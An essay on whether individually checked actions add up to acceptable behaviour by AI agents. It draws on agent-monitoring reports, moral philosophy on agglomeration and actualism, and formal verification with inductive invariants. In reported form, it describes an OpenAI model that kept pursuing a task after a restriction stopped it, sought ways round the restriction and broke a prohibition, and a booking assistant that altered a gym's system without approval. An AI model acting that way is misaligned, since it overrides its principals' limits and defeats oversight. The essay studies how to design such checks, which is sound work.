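# Whether Individually Safe Actions Add Up to Trustworthy Behaviour in AI Agents

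## Checking an agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as reading files, running code, sending messages or making payments. Most agents now in use have a large language model at their core, as chatbots do. *Trustworthy agents*, an explainer from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. Suppose a user wants the receipts from a business trip entered in the company's expense system. The agent transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. Agents have no agreed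 exact definition, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy them, but most proposed definitions include some independent planning and acting over several steps.

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. The ordered series of actions and observations in one run of the agent is its trajectory. In the notation of Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, a trajectory of n steps is

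τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

where a₁ is the first action, o₁ is what the agent observes after it, and so on. Their own runs had between 2 and 25 steps. Agents in commercial use can go on for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile had risen above 45 minutes by January 2026.

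An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the agent's conduct, usually controls the agent with a per-action check, which is a rule, a model or a person that allows or blocks one proposed action at a time. A rule can be a simple setting. For example, users of Claude's apps can let the agent read their calendar but require it to ask before sending invitations. The check can also be a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action the agent proposes and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

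Ultimately, though, the overseer cares about the global policy, the set of requirements on the agent's conduct as a whole, such as keeping customer data inside the company or finishing the month within budget. An overseer who checks actions one at a time has to infer that the whole trajectory is acceptable because every action in it passed its check.

Concluding that an agent's actions are acceptable together because a check allowed each one takes two inferences. The first, from "the check allowed this action" to "this action, taken by itself, is acceptable", fails whenever the check makes a mistake. The second, from the acceptability of each action to the acceptability of all of them together, can fail even when no check has made a mistake. This second inference is composition, which infers a property of the whole from the same property of its parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori call its failure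 safety drift and define it formally as a trajectory that, as a whole, violates a safety requirement even though safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t. In their leading example, an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to someone outside the organisation. Although each action is routine office work, the sequence leaks confidential data.

### Why overseers judge single actions

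Checking actions one at a time makes sense because a single action is quick to judge, whereas nobody can read through several hundred steps in seconds. It takes one comparison of two numbers to tell whether an order costs less than $1,000. A person can settle a well-phrased request in seconds, which is why IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to spare the approver long logs and raw data.

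Checking each action before it happens also lets the overseer stop a payment or an email that could not be recalled afterwards. A review of the completed trajectory would come too late. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, outgoing communications and payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns against checking too seldom. If an organisation decides what an agent may do only once, at start-up, an intruder can later exploit the outdated permission. In one of the paper's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems and reviews the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve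 payments without setting off an alert. Checking each action afresh is a real improvement on a single check at the start.

Checking actions one at a time can also help assign blame, because each check can leave a record of what the agent proposed and who or what allowed it. IMDA wants organisations to give every agent its own identity, tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and record each delegation of authority, so that somebody is answerable for what the agent does. An auditor, an insurer or a court can use a record that names who was responsible for a bad action.

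Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but the company also hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code, the gap between them and the classifier is large. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of requests for single permissions, so they seem to look harder when they can see more at once.

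All of this concerns the first step in the inference, from "allowed" to "acceptable by itself". A classifier that caught all 1,053 commands would make that step secure, but the actions it allowed could still be unacceptable in combination. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy has the same limit. Its data from outside customers consisted of single tool calls, and the company says it could not reconstruct how those calls combine into longer sequences of behaviour.

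### Six orders of $900

Actions that each pass a check can together break a policy, even when nothing else goes wrong. For example, a company lets a purchasing agent place any order under $1,000 without sign-off and gives it a monthly budget of $5,000. The budget is the global policy, and the $1,000 threshold is the per-action check. IMDA mentions this kind of check, approval for purchases above a certain amount, as an ordinary option. If the agent places six $900 orders in a month, each one passes, but the total is $5,400, which is $400 over budget.

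Five orders that each cost less than $1,000 must together cost less than $5,000, so the check guarantees that the company stays within its $5,000 budget in any month with five orders or fewer. With six orders, the total could exceed the budget. In general, n orders that each cost less than a threshold c are certain to stay within a budget B as long as n × c is no greater than B. A company that tested its agent on short runs would see the check succeed every time and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it always will.

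Per-action checks are attractive because they assign responsibility clearly, but here none of the six orders is clearly the wrong one. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training models to judge an agent's single steps, also includes a prompt for judging whole trajectories, which tells the judge to name the first or primary unsafe step. The sixth order is the natural answer only because it took the total past $5,000. It differs from the first order only in its date, and if the agent had placed the orders in a different sequence, the judge would have blamed a different purchase.

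A check that read the running total for the month would stop the sixth order, but it would be judging that order together with the five before it rather than by itself. The formal definition of safety drift does not specify how much of the past belongs to an action's "context". All six orders go through if the context includes no history, but the sixth is stopped if it includes the full month.

The pattern also doesn't depend on money or ill will. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of the portion set aside for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local checks, but the network eventually misses its required recovery time. In the other example, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges that are each justified but together breach an observation requirement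 in the care pathway. Both examples are illustrations in a paper about research directions, not recorded incidents. Neither involves an attacker, so better defences against intruders would not help.

### Safe and legitimate

So far, "acceptable" has covered both safety and legitimacy. An action or trajectory is safe if it does not cause, or make unacceptably likely, the harms the overseer wants to prevent. It is legitimate if the agent was entitled to carry it out, given who authorised what and for what purpose. The purchasing agent's behaviour can be safe without being legitimate, and vice versa.

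| | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The agent orders $900 of printer paper that the office manager asked for, from an approved supplier. | The agent spends $900 of the paper budget on good chairs at a fair price. Nobody is worse off, and nobody authorised chairs. |
| **Unsafe** | The agent orders the cleaning solvent that the manager specified and was entitled to buy. Its fumes are dangerous in the unventilated storeroom. | The agent pays $900 to a fraudulent supplier that no one had approved, and sends it the company's bank details. |

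The six orders together belong in the right-hand column because the agent had no authority to spend more than $5,000. Their row depends on more than the amounts. The extra $400 may do no harm if the goods are useful and the company has cash to spare, but if the company needed that money to repair a fire alarm, the trajectory is unsafe as well.

Existing schemes differ in how they treat the distinction. IMDA lists "unauthorised actions", which fall outside the agent's permitted scope, separately from "erroneous" ones, such as making an appointment on the wrong date. *StepGuard* gives a single action the same "unsafe" label whether it advances a harmful workflow or exceeds the authorised scope. Anthropic separated the two when it graded Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and using another scale for how explicitly the user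 had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and whose harm was at the level of damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic classifier. Explicitness is only a rough stand-in for legitimacy, because users can explicitly request things they have no right to order and can authorise many actions without spelling them out.

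A minor case from Australia shows why the second question matters. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user got the booking, and an overseer who looked only for serious harm would find little to object to beyond the other customer's lost place on the waiting list. But neither the gym nor the user had agreed to what the assistant did.

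### What OpenAI reported in July 2026

The worry about composition has also come up at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes the company's limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In the reported incidents, the model kept pursuing its task after a restriction had stopped it, looked for ways round the restriction, and at least once did something its instructions prohibited. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company paused internal access to the model. It restored limited access after making several changes, including monitoring whole trajectories.

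Many safeguards for AI assistants deal with one action at a time. The system blocks forbidden actions and asks the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI writes that for a model whose work may unfold over hours, days or even weeks, "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices to track the intent of the overall trajectory". The overseer also has to consider what outcome the agent is working towards over the whole sequence of actions.

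This is a company's account of its own model. It covers a handful of incidents and gives no rates, so an outsider cannot tell how often a trajectory went wrong while every step in it looked fine. Some of the evidence may also reflect weak checks more than a failure of composition, because a better check on single actions could in principle catch an action that breaks an explicit instruction. The evidence about persistence is harder to explain this way. A model that keeps trying for hours after a refusal gives the overseer a long series of attempts to judge instead of one, and a check with no record of its earlier refusals has to treat the twentieth attempt at the same forbidden end as if it were the first. The trouble also continued after July, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported a further pause in September.

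### How the inference can fail

Persistence is one of several ways acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable whole, and the purchasing agent can illustrate the main ones. Effects accumulate, as they did over the six orders. Sometimes a violation shows only across runs. If each run is a single purchase, no single run can show that the agent always favours one of two equally good suppliers. Errors also accumulate, so a check that is wrong about one order in a hundred looks dependable on any given day but will very probably be wrong at least once over five hundred orders. Agents interact, so the purchasing agents of three departments may each keep to their own budgets and together empty the account they share. Finally, an agent may keep acting after its authority has ended. If the manager who wanted desks for a new office cancels the move, the agent may go on buying desks while staying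 under $1,000 an order and within its budget.

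## Can two permitted acts be forbidden together?

Moral philosophers have debated the same inference about human conduct. Suppose Dr York's patient, Zeke, needs one of two drugs. Either would cure him, but the two together would kill him. York may give either drug, but not both. The example comes from a book manuscript by Douglas Portmore, who concluded from it that a moral theory has to judge sequences of acts as well as single ones. Chappell (2009) rejected that conclusion in *Portmore on Possibilism*, a post on his philosophy blog.

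Agglomeration is the principle that if each of two acts is permitted, doing both is permitted. With P for "it is permitted to do", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then", it reads

(P(A) ∧ P(B)) → P(A ∧ B)

If agglomeration held, acts that are permitted individually would also be permitted together. York's case is a counterexample, and standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation and permission, shows why. The theory starts from a set of acceptable courses of events. An act is permitted if it occurs in at least one of them and obligatory if it occurs in all of them. York has two acceptable courses, giving only A and giving only B. Giving A is therefore permitted, and so is giving B, but giving both is not, because neither course includes both drugs.

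Obligation does agglomerate in this logic. With O for "it is obligatory to do",

(O(A) ∧ O(B)) → O(A ∧ B)

If two acts each occur in every acceptable course, they also occur together in every one. A doctor who must check the dose and must sterilise the needle must do both. An obligatory act also never clashes with a permitted one, because the permitted act occurs in some acceptable course and the obligatory act occurs there too. Two permitted acts can therefore be forbidden together only if both are optional, as York's are. Some philosophers claim to have counterexamples to agglomeration even for obligations. Boylan (2023) sides with the standard view about what people are obliged to do, but argues that agglomeration fails when "ought" expresses an expectation, as in "the train ought to be here by now".

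### Judging an act in its circumstances

In the comments under *Portmore on Possibilism*, Portmore points out that people do judge sequences of acts. He judges it wrong for York to give one drug and then the other. He argues that a theory that assigns a status only to single acts can't account for that judgement, because the status of the parts doesn't settle the status of the whole. He adds that some duties, such as the duty to give to charity, leave people free to choose when to act, and that only a sequence of acts can fulfil them.

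Chappell thinks this confuses kinds of act with particular acts. Giving drug B is a kind of act, which may be fine on one occasion and wrong on another. Giving drug B to Zeke when he has already taken drug A is a particular act, and it is wrong. In a follow-up post, *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), Chappell compares drinking and driving. "One shouldn't drink and drive" means that one shouldn't drive when drunk, and Chappell doesn't see what calling the whole sequence wrong would add. Similarly, on his view, if a man has a duty to give to charity either at the office or at home, and he gave nothing at the office, then giving nothing at home is wrong.

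Chappell expects that any forbidden sequence will contain at least one act that is forbidden once its circumstances are fully described. If he is right, a sequence is permitted whenever every act in it, fully described, is permitted. Robert Nozick's principle that just steps from a just starting point lead to a just result has the same form. Chappell's claim looks less secure where no single step makes a noticeable difference, as with Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who turns up his own pain by imperceptible amounts until it is unbearable.

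Once York has given drug A, the reply works, because giving drug B would then kill Zeke, and anyone who knows what Zeke has taken can see that. Portmore concedes this but says it doesn't affect his argument about sequences.

Before York has given either drug, Zeke's history is no longer enough to determine whether York should give drug A. Suppose York will give drug B this afternoon whatever he does this morning. Giving drug A this morning would then lead to Zeke's death, and withholding it would lead to his recovery, so York should withhold it. But if York will stop after drug A, giving it is right. Zeke's history is the same in both cases, and only what York will do next differs. A full description of the first act therefore has to include later acts as well as earlier ones.

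York might also hold a syringe in each hand and inject both drugs at once. Neither injection then comes first, and each is wrong only because of the other. Chappell discusses a similar case in a later post, *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009). Portmore had asked him whether a driver should brake if braking while turning left would be very good and braking while turning right very bad. Chappell answers that braking is only part of an option, and that the driver should decide about the brake and the wheel together. He also counts some extended activities, such as driving to the store, as single acts if a decision made now will carry them through. These allowances give the right result for the two syringes, but they also widen his "single act" to cover everything the agent can settle with one decision, which makes it much more like the sequences Portmore wanted to judge.

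### Maximalism and omnism

Portmore has since developed a theory in which an act is permissible because it belongs to a permissible course of action. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) starts from the fact that a person often can't do one thing without doing another. For example, nobody can bake a pumpkin pie without baking a pie, or stretch and then go for a run without going for a run. Portmore says that the more specific option entails the less specific one. A maximal option is one that no other option entails, because it already specifies everything the agent could settle.

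According to maximalism, a moral theory should apply its basic test directly only to maximal options. Any other option is permitted if and only if a permitted maximal option entails it. According to omnism, a moral theory should apply its test directly to every option, however specific or vague. Portmore thinks nearly every existing moral theory is omnist, including the standard versions of utilitarianism and Kantianism.

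Maximalism explains why agglomeration fails for York. Giving only drug A passes the test, and so does giving only drug B. Each injection is permitted as part of a different course of action, but every course that includes both is lethal. On this view, permission to give drug A means only that some acceptable course of action includes giving it. It does not guarantee that York will follow such a course.

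Portmore's main argument for maximalism is that three plausible claims contradict one another:

1. When no other moral consideration pulls the other way, an act is permitted if and only if no alternative would have better consequences.
2. If an act is permitted, so is every act that it entails.
3. An act with the best consequences can entail an act that doesn't have the best consequences.

He supports the third claim with a case in which Doc's patient, Pat, needs an injection. The proper dose would be best for everyone, and an improper dose would kill Pat. If Doc gives no injection, Pat will suffer for a few days until another doctor treats him. But Doc hates people of Pat's race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she were to inject him, she would use an improper dose. Injecting the proper dose has the best consequences, so by the first claim it is permitted. It entails injecting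 Pat, so by the second claim injecting Pat is permitted too. But if Doc were to inject Pat, Pat would die, which is worse than suffering for a few days. So by the first claim injecting Pat is not permitted, which is a contradiction.

Portmore gives up the first claim and applies its test only to maximal options. On this view, Doc may inject Pat because she may inject him with the proper dose. An omnist could reach the same verdicts by making the basic test whether some morally optimal maximal option entails the act. Portmore replies that this is an odd explanation of why the best course of action is permitted, since being the best should be enough. That seems right, but it is an objection to the explanation, so someone who only wants correct verdicts has little reason to prefer maximalism to an omnist theory that gives the same ones.

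The difficulty can also arise outside theories about consequences. Brown (2017), in *Maximalism and the structure of acts*, observes that it can arise for any property that is supposed to make acts right, including conformity to a universal maxim, if an act can have the property while entailing an act that lacks it. Brown defends maximalism by studying which acts imply which. One worry is that a description of an act may never be complete. If a person can think of a number greater than ten, perhaps there is always a still greater number to think of, and no option is maximal. Portmore adopts a remedy from Brown, which is to stop adding detail once further detail would make no moral difference.

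Another of Portmore's cases reverses York's. Dr Singh can cure her patient of a painful condition only by injecting two drugs at the same moment, one with each hand. Either drug alone would kill him at once, and with neither he would be in pain for the rest of his life. Singh has a grudge and is going to give him just one. Whichever drug she gave, she wouldn't give the other. A judge who looked at what would follow from each injection would forbid it, although Singh ought to give both. Maximalism permits each injection because it permits the pair.

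Portmore also considers the theory that a larger act is permitted whenever it contains a permitted smaller one, which is the opposite of maximalism. He quickly dismisses it because, if a father may feed his daughter, the theory would also permit him to feed her shards of glass, which is a way of feeding her.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that even a complete list of someone's outward acts can leave out something important. In a version of his example that Portmore discusses, you can sign up for a game with two boxes, where you must accept the contents of any box you take, even a debt. One box visibly holds $1,000. After signing up, you learn that the other holds $1 if you already intended to take both when you signed up, and $1,000,001 if you didn't. A player who intends from the start to take both ends up with $1,001. A player who waits to decide until it is clear that the second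 box holds no debt ends up with $1,001,001. Both players sign up and take both boxes, so a theory that considers only voluntary acts can't recommend one player's approach over the other's.

Portmore's solution is to include intentions and other attitudes in the description of a maximal option. Gustafsson's own solution was combinative consequentialism. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) explains that this theory ranks combinations of acts, each including everything the agent would do and nothing else, and that a single act then gets its status from the combinations that contain it. Gustafsson wanted an act's status not to depend on which acts the agent actually performs, a requirement that most other solutions violate. But combinative consequentialism resembles maximalism in the way that matters for composition, because it also evaluates the whole before the parts.

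### Professor Procrastinate

Critics of maximalism most often cite the case of Professor Procrastinate, which the philosopher Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student needs comments on a paper before presenting it as a job talk. If the professor agrees to review the paper and does so, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never does the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely fail to do it.

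Possibilism is the view that people ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their lives. Agreeing belongs to that series, so on this view the professor ought to agree. Actualism is the view that what people ought to do depends on what would in fact happen if they did it. On this view the professor ought to decline, because agreeing would leave the student with nothing.

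Possibilism says the professor ought to agree to do the review, however terrible it would be if she agreed and then did nothing. Its defenders reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and do the review, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't do it. They add that good advice can differ from what someone ought to do. In an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, hundreds of lives depend on a child's turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. Nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

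Actualism seems to excuse people because of their own bad character. The professor escapes a duty to the student by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills someone now. Actualists have to say that he should kill someone now, even though he could refrain from killing anyone.

Chappell, an actualist, compares the professor's future self to another person whose cooperation she can't count on in *Actualism and Complex Actions*. If an intention to write the review had a 50% chance of succeeding, she should agree only if agreeing had a higher expected value than declining. He denies that this panders to vice, because an agent who can break a bad habit now should do so.

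Portmore thinks the case leaves out a crucial detail, whether the professor can do anything now to ensure that she does the review. If a firm resolution today would be enough, agreeing and doing the review is an option for her, and she ought to take it. If she will later put the review off whatever she resolves today, that option isn't open to her now, and she shouldn't agree. So maximalism doesn't give the verdict its critics find absurd.

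Portmore and Chappell now nearly agree on this point. Both count a prediction about the agent's later conduct only if no decision she makes now would change that conduct. The objection about bad character still applies to this compromise, because someone whose vices are too strong to control today escapes some duties. But the compromise seems better than either extreme, since the professor doesn't have to rely on a review that she can't now ensure will be written, and she can't use laziness as an excuse if she could overcome it with a resolution.

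Prediction matters more for the professor than for York because York's harm can be stopped later. Someone who waits until York picks up the second syringe can still save Zeke by taking it away. The professor's second wrong is a failure to act, and by the time it is clear that she hasn't done the review, it is too late for the student to ask anyone else. A judge who relied only on her past conduct in this matter would have no grounds to object when she agreed to do the review.

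### Comparing an act only with leaving it undone

Gustafsson now defends a view that does without complete courses of action. It compares each voluntary act with a single alternative, which is not doing that act. An act ought to be done if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it, and it is wrong if its outcome is worse. He calls this approach to alternatives minimalism and traces it to Jeremy Bentham. (Portmore uses the same name for the shards-of-glass theory, which is a different view.)

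Gustafsson argues for minimalism from the meaning of "ought". If someone ought to do an act, then not doing it is wrong. A theory that compares an act only with other fully specified acts doesn't directly assess not doing it, so it needs a second, derivative rule to explain why that would be wrong. Minimalism assesses both doing the act and not doing it with one comparison.

If minimalism is combined with actualism, as in Gustafsson's paper, even obligation fails to agglomerate. Suppose York is going to give Zeke neither drug, and if he gave one, he still wouldn't give the other. Giving drug A would cure Zeke and not giving it would leave him ill, so York ought to give drug A. For the same reason, he ought to give drug B. But giving both would kill Zeke, so York ought not to give both.

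In *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, Nair finds the same failure in the case of Professor Procrastinate. Under Bentham's test, the professor ought to agree and do the review, and she also ought to decline, although she can't do both. Nair contrasts this with a test taken from G. E. Moore, on which an act is obligatory only if its outcome is better than that of every available act that the agent couldn't do along with it. Moore's test preserves agglomeration for obligation. It doesn't require York to give drug A in particular, because giving only drug B would be just as good. But it requires the professor to agree and do the review without requiring her to agree, which Nair counts against it.

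Minimalism can also seem to demand terrible things. In a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, an absent-minded grandfather is about to give his three-year-old granddaughter arsenic instead of the water she asked for. Drain cleaner would injure her badly but wouldn't kill her. Minimalism implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner, since that is better than what would happen otherwise. Gustafsson accepts the implication and replies that a conscientious person considers everything the theory requires. It also requires the grandfather to give her water, which is the only way for him to do nothing wrong. Once he does, it is no longer true that he ought to give her drain cleaner. The theory's guidance comes, in Gustafsson's words, from "all of its deontic verdicts, rather than each individual verdict". This defence is coherent, but it means that anyone following the theory has to consider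 its verdicts together, even though it judges each act separately.

### What the judge of a single act has to know

These views differ in practice when someone has to decide whether York may give Zeke drug A this morning. In one version, York also plans to give drug B this afternoon, but he could still drop the plan. In the other, he will give drug B whatever he decides now, although he will be free to refrain when the time comes.

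| View | Drug A, if York could still drop his plan | Drug A, if nothing York decides now will stop him later | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Permitted | Permitted | Everything York could do from now on, but nothing about what he will do |
| Maximalism, with Portmore's account of options | Permitted | Forbidden | Which courses of action York can secure by what he decides now, and whether an acceptable one includes drug A |
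| Minimalism, combined with actualism | Forbidden | Forbidden | What York would go on to do if he gave drug A, and what he would do if he didn't |

Chappell's actualism agrees with Portmore's maximalism in both versions, provided that the judge takes York's options whole.

In the first version, a possibilist or a maximalist can permit York to inject drug A in the morning without approving of his overall course of action. Judging that injection alone doesn't reveal that York is on course to kill Zeke. To object before the afternoon, they have to ask what York plans to do and assess the two injections together.

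A minimalist can object in the morning. As long as York plans to give both drugs, each injection is wrong, because Zeke would recover if York left out either one. But if the judge enforced both verdicts, Zeke would get no drug at all. Once the judge has stopped York from giving drug A, only drug B will cure Zeke, so the judge has to withdraw the verdict against it.

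## When checking each step is enough

A pharmacist who hands out drugs one at a time can protect Zeke without knowing York's plans. Before she releases drug A or drug B, she checks whether Zeke has already had the other one. Checking each request this way guarantees that the whole treatment never includes both drugs, even if York intends to give both. Computer scientists use the same method to prove that a program never enters a bad state, and it is the best argument for checking an agent's actions step by step.

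### Inductive invariants

The method describes the agent's situation as a state, a record of everything that matters for the policy. Each action leads from one state to another, and a state is reachable if some series of allowed actions leads to it from a starting state. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, from a course on such systems, uses the term "counterexample to safety" for a reachable state outside the set where the designer wants the system to stay. An overseer wants to know there are no counterexamples, but an agent that works for hours can reach far too many states for anyone to inspect.

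An inductive invariant makes the inspection unnecessary. It is a condition on states that meets three requirements:

1. It holds in every starting state.
2. If it holds in a state, it still holds after any action that the check allows there.
3. It doesn't hold in any forbidden state.

The tutorial for Ivy, a tool for designing and verifying protocols, calls requirement 1 initiation and requirement 2 consecution.

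The proof is by induction over the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on in any run of the agent. The invariant holds in s₀ by requirement 1. If it holds in some state sₖ, it also holds in sₖ₊₁ by requirement 2, because the check allowed the action that led there. The invariant therefore holds in every state the run reaches, and by requirement 3, none of those states is forbidden.

This argument does not depend on the length of the run. An inductive invariant covers the five-hundredth order as well as the first, while the $1,000 threshold guaranteed nothing after the fifth. Verifying an inductive invariant also takes little work. Two calls to a SAT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, are enough to establish requirements 1 and 2, according to *Incremental Inductive Verification* (2020), a set of lecture slides from the University of Udine.

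For the purchasing agent, the state is the amount spent so far this month, and the forbidden states are those above $5,000. The check allows an order only if

spent so far + price ≤ $5,000

The invariant is that the agent has spent at most $5,000. This is true at the start of the month, when it has spent nothing, and no order that passes the check can make it false. After five $900 orders, the check would block another $900 order but allow one for $500.

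The definition of safety drift left open how much of the past belongs to an action's context. An invariant also settles this, because the context has to include only what the invariant refers to. Here that is one number, so the check can ignore what the five earlier orders were for. The same approach would stop the agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider. The state would record whether the agent has opened a confidential file, and if so, the check would refuse any email to an outsider. This is stricter than the policy requires, because it would also stop the agent from emailing a restaurant to book a table.

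The proof covers only the written policy. It shows that the purchasing agent never exceeds its spending authority, which is one part of acting legitimately. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent that passes this check every time could still send $900 to a fraudulent supplier.

### Commitments and unrecoverable states

Suppose the agent has spent $3,600 and now signs a contract for office desks, with nothing to pay today and $2,000 due on the 28th. Signing adds nothing to the amount spent, so the check allows it. On the 28th the supplier collects the money and the total rises to $5,600, even if the agent has bought nothing else in the meantime.

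The agent goes over budget on the 28th, but the mistake was allowing the signature, because by the 28th the company can only pay or break its contract. A state is recoverable if there is still some way to continue without breaking the policy, and unrecoverable otherwise. After the signature, the agent is in an unrecoverable state, even though it has spent only $3,600 and would still pass a check on its spending.

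In terms of the proof, the contract adds a new kind of action, paying a bill that has fallen due, which the check can't refuse. That action can push spending above $5,000, so requirement 2 fails. The remedy is to count what the agent has promised to pay as well as what it has paid. The invariant becomes

spent so far + promised but unpaid ≤ $5,000

and the check allows an order or a contract only if its price, added to both amounts, keeps the sum within $5,000. Paying a bill moves money from "promised" to "spent" and leaves the sum unchanged, so requirement 2 holds again. The check now refuses the desks, because $3,600 plus $2,000 is too much. Commitments also carry over from month to month. If the agent could sign in September for $6,000 due in October, October would begin with requirement 1 already broken, so the check has to keep a separate sum for every month in which a payment falls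 due.

With the new check in place, the agent has spent at most $5,000 in every reachable state, but that statement by itself is still not inductive. If the agent had spent $4,000 and promised $2,000, its spending would be within the limit, but paying the bill would break it. The agent can never reach this state, but a proof that relies only on the spending limit cannot exclude it. As the Ivy tutorial points out, not every invariant is inductive. The condition the company cares about is usually too weak to serve as the check, so somebody has to find a stronger one by working out which states the agent could reach.

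Letting an agent enter a recoverable state can still be a mistake. Suppose the desk contract allows free cancellation until the 20th. The agent could cancel after signing, but a check that can only block actions can't make it do so. The company would be relying on the agent as the student relies on Professor Procrastinate. To be confident of staying within budget, the company should allow the contract only if something other than the agent will cancel it in time, such as an automatic cancellation on the 19th.

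### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that every action goes through the check. If the agent can also pay with a company card saved in its browser, or if a colleague draws on the same budget, some spending bypasses the check. Agents may also undermine this assumption themselves. In the incidents OpenAI reported in July 2026, its model looked for ways around a restriction that had stopped it.

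The check must also use the correct current state. Suppose the agent has spent $4,000 and submits two $900 orders at the same moment. If the check reads the total for both orders before recording either, it uses the $4,000 total each time and allows both, which brings spending to $5,800, over the limit. The usual remedy is to process requests one at a time and record each approved amount as committed before allowing the next.

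Finally, someone has to know what each action does. A $900 order may cost $1,050 with delivery, and a $50 subscription may renew every month. For purchases, the company can solve this by requiring the full price in advance. It is much harder for a programming agent that asks to run a long script on a networked computer, because the check may be unable to predict reliably what state the script will leave behind. The mathematics is equally valid for both agents, but the company has far less reason to believe that the assumptions behind it are true of the programming agent.

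### Promises that depend on each other

One program rarely observes and controls everything. Suppose a separate bookkeeping program keeps the running total. The purchasing agent stays within budget if the total it reads is correct, and the total is correct if the agent reports every order at its true price. In assume-guarantee reasoning, we prove each part correct assuming the others behave as specified, and then combine the results.

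Combining them is delicate because, as Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications*, a component has to work properly only if its surroundings do, and those surroundings include the other components. The argument looks circular, since the agent and the bookkeeper are each reliable because the other is.

The circle is harmless if each promise relies only on what has happened so far:

- If the total has been correct up to now, the agent's next order will stay within budget and the agent will report it truthfully.
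- If the agent has reported every order truthfully up to now, the next total will be correct.

The earlier induction also works for two parts at once. At the start of the month there are no orders and the total is zero, so neither part has broken its promise. After that, neither part can fail first, and they can't both fail at the same step, because each is guaranteed to keep its promise at a step if the other has kept its own at every earlier step.

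The agent's promise should be worded so that a later bookkeeping error can't excuse earlier overspending. The wording "if the bookkeeper is always right, the agent never overspends" allows this. If the agent overspends on the 10th and the bookkeeper makes an unrelated error on the 20th, the bookkeeper wasn't always right, so the agent has technically kept its promise. Abadi and Lamport had written specifications in this form before they noticed the problem. In *Conjoining Specifications*, they instead require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption, so an agent that overspends on the 10th breaks its promise whatever the bookkeeper does later.

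Promises about what will eventually happen can fail in a different way. If a buyer promises to pay once the desks arrive, and the supplier promises to ship them once the buyer has paid, both can keep their promises by doing nothing forever. Circular promises like these may therefore be enough to prove that the agent never overspends, but not that the desks will arrive.

Patrick Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proves the limit of this reasoning stated in its title. A rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything true, so any sound rule of this kind misses some systems that work. An overseer can accept the effort wasted on a missed proof, since a false proof would lose money. A more serious limit for agents is that part of their environment comes with no guarantees. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe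 in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. The company can prove things about its agent and its bookkeeper, but it can only assume that a supplier will charge the price it quoted.

### Approval-directed agents

To use an invariant, someone has to specify in advance which states are forbidden. For many tasks nobody can do this, but a person can often tell whether a proposed step is a good idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a design for AI agents on this ability in *Approval directed agents* (2014).

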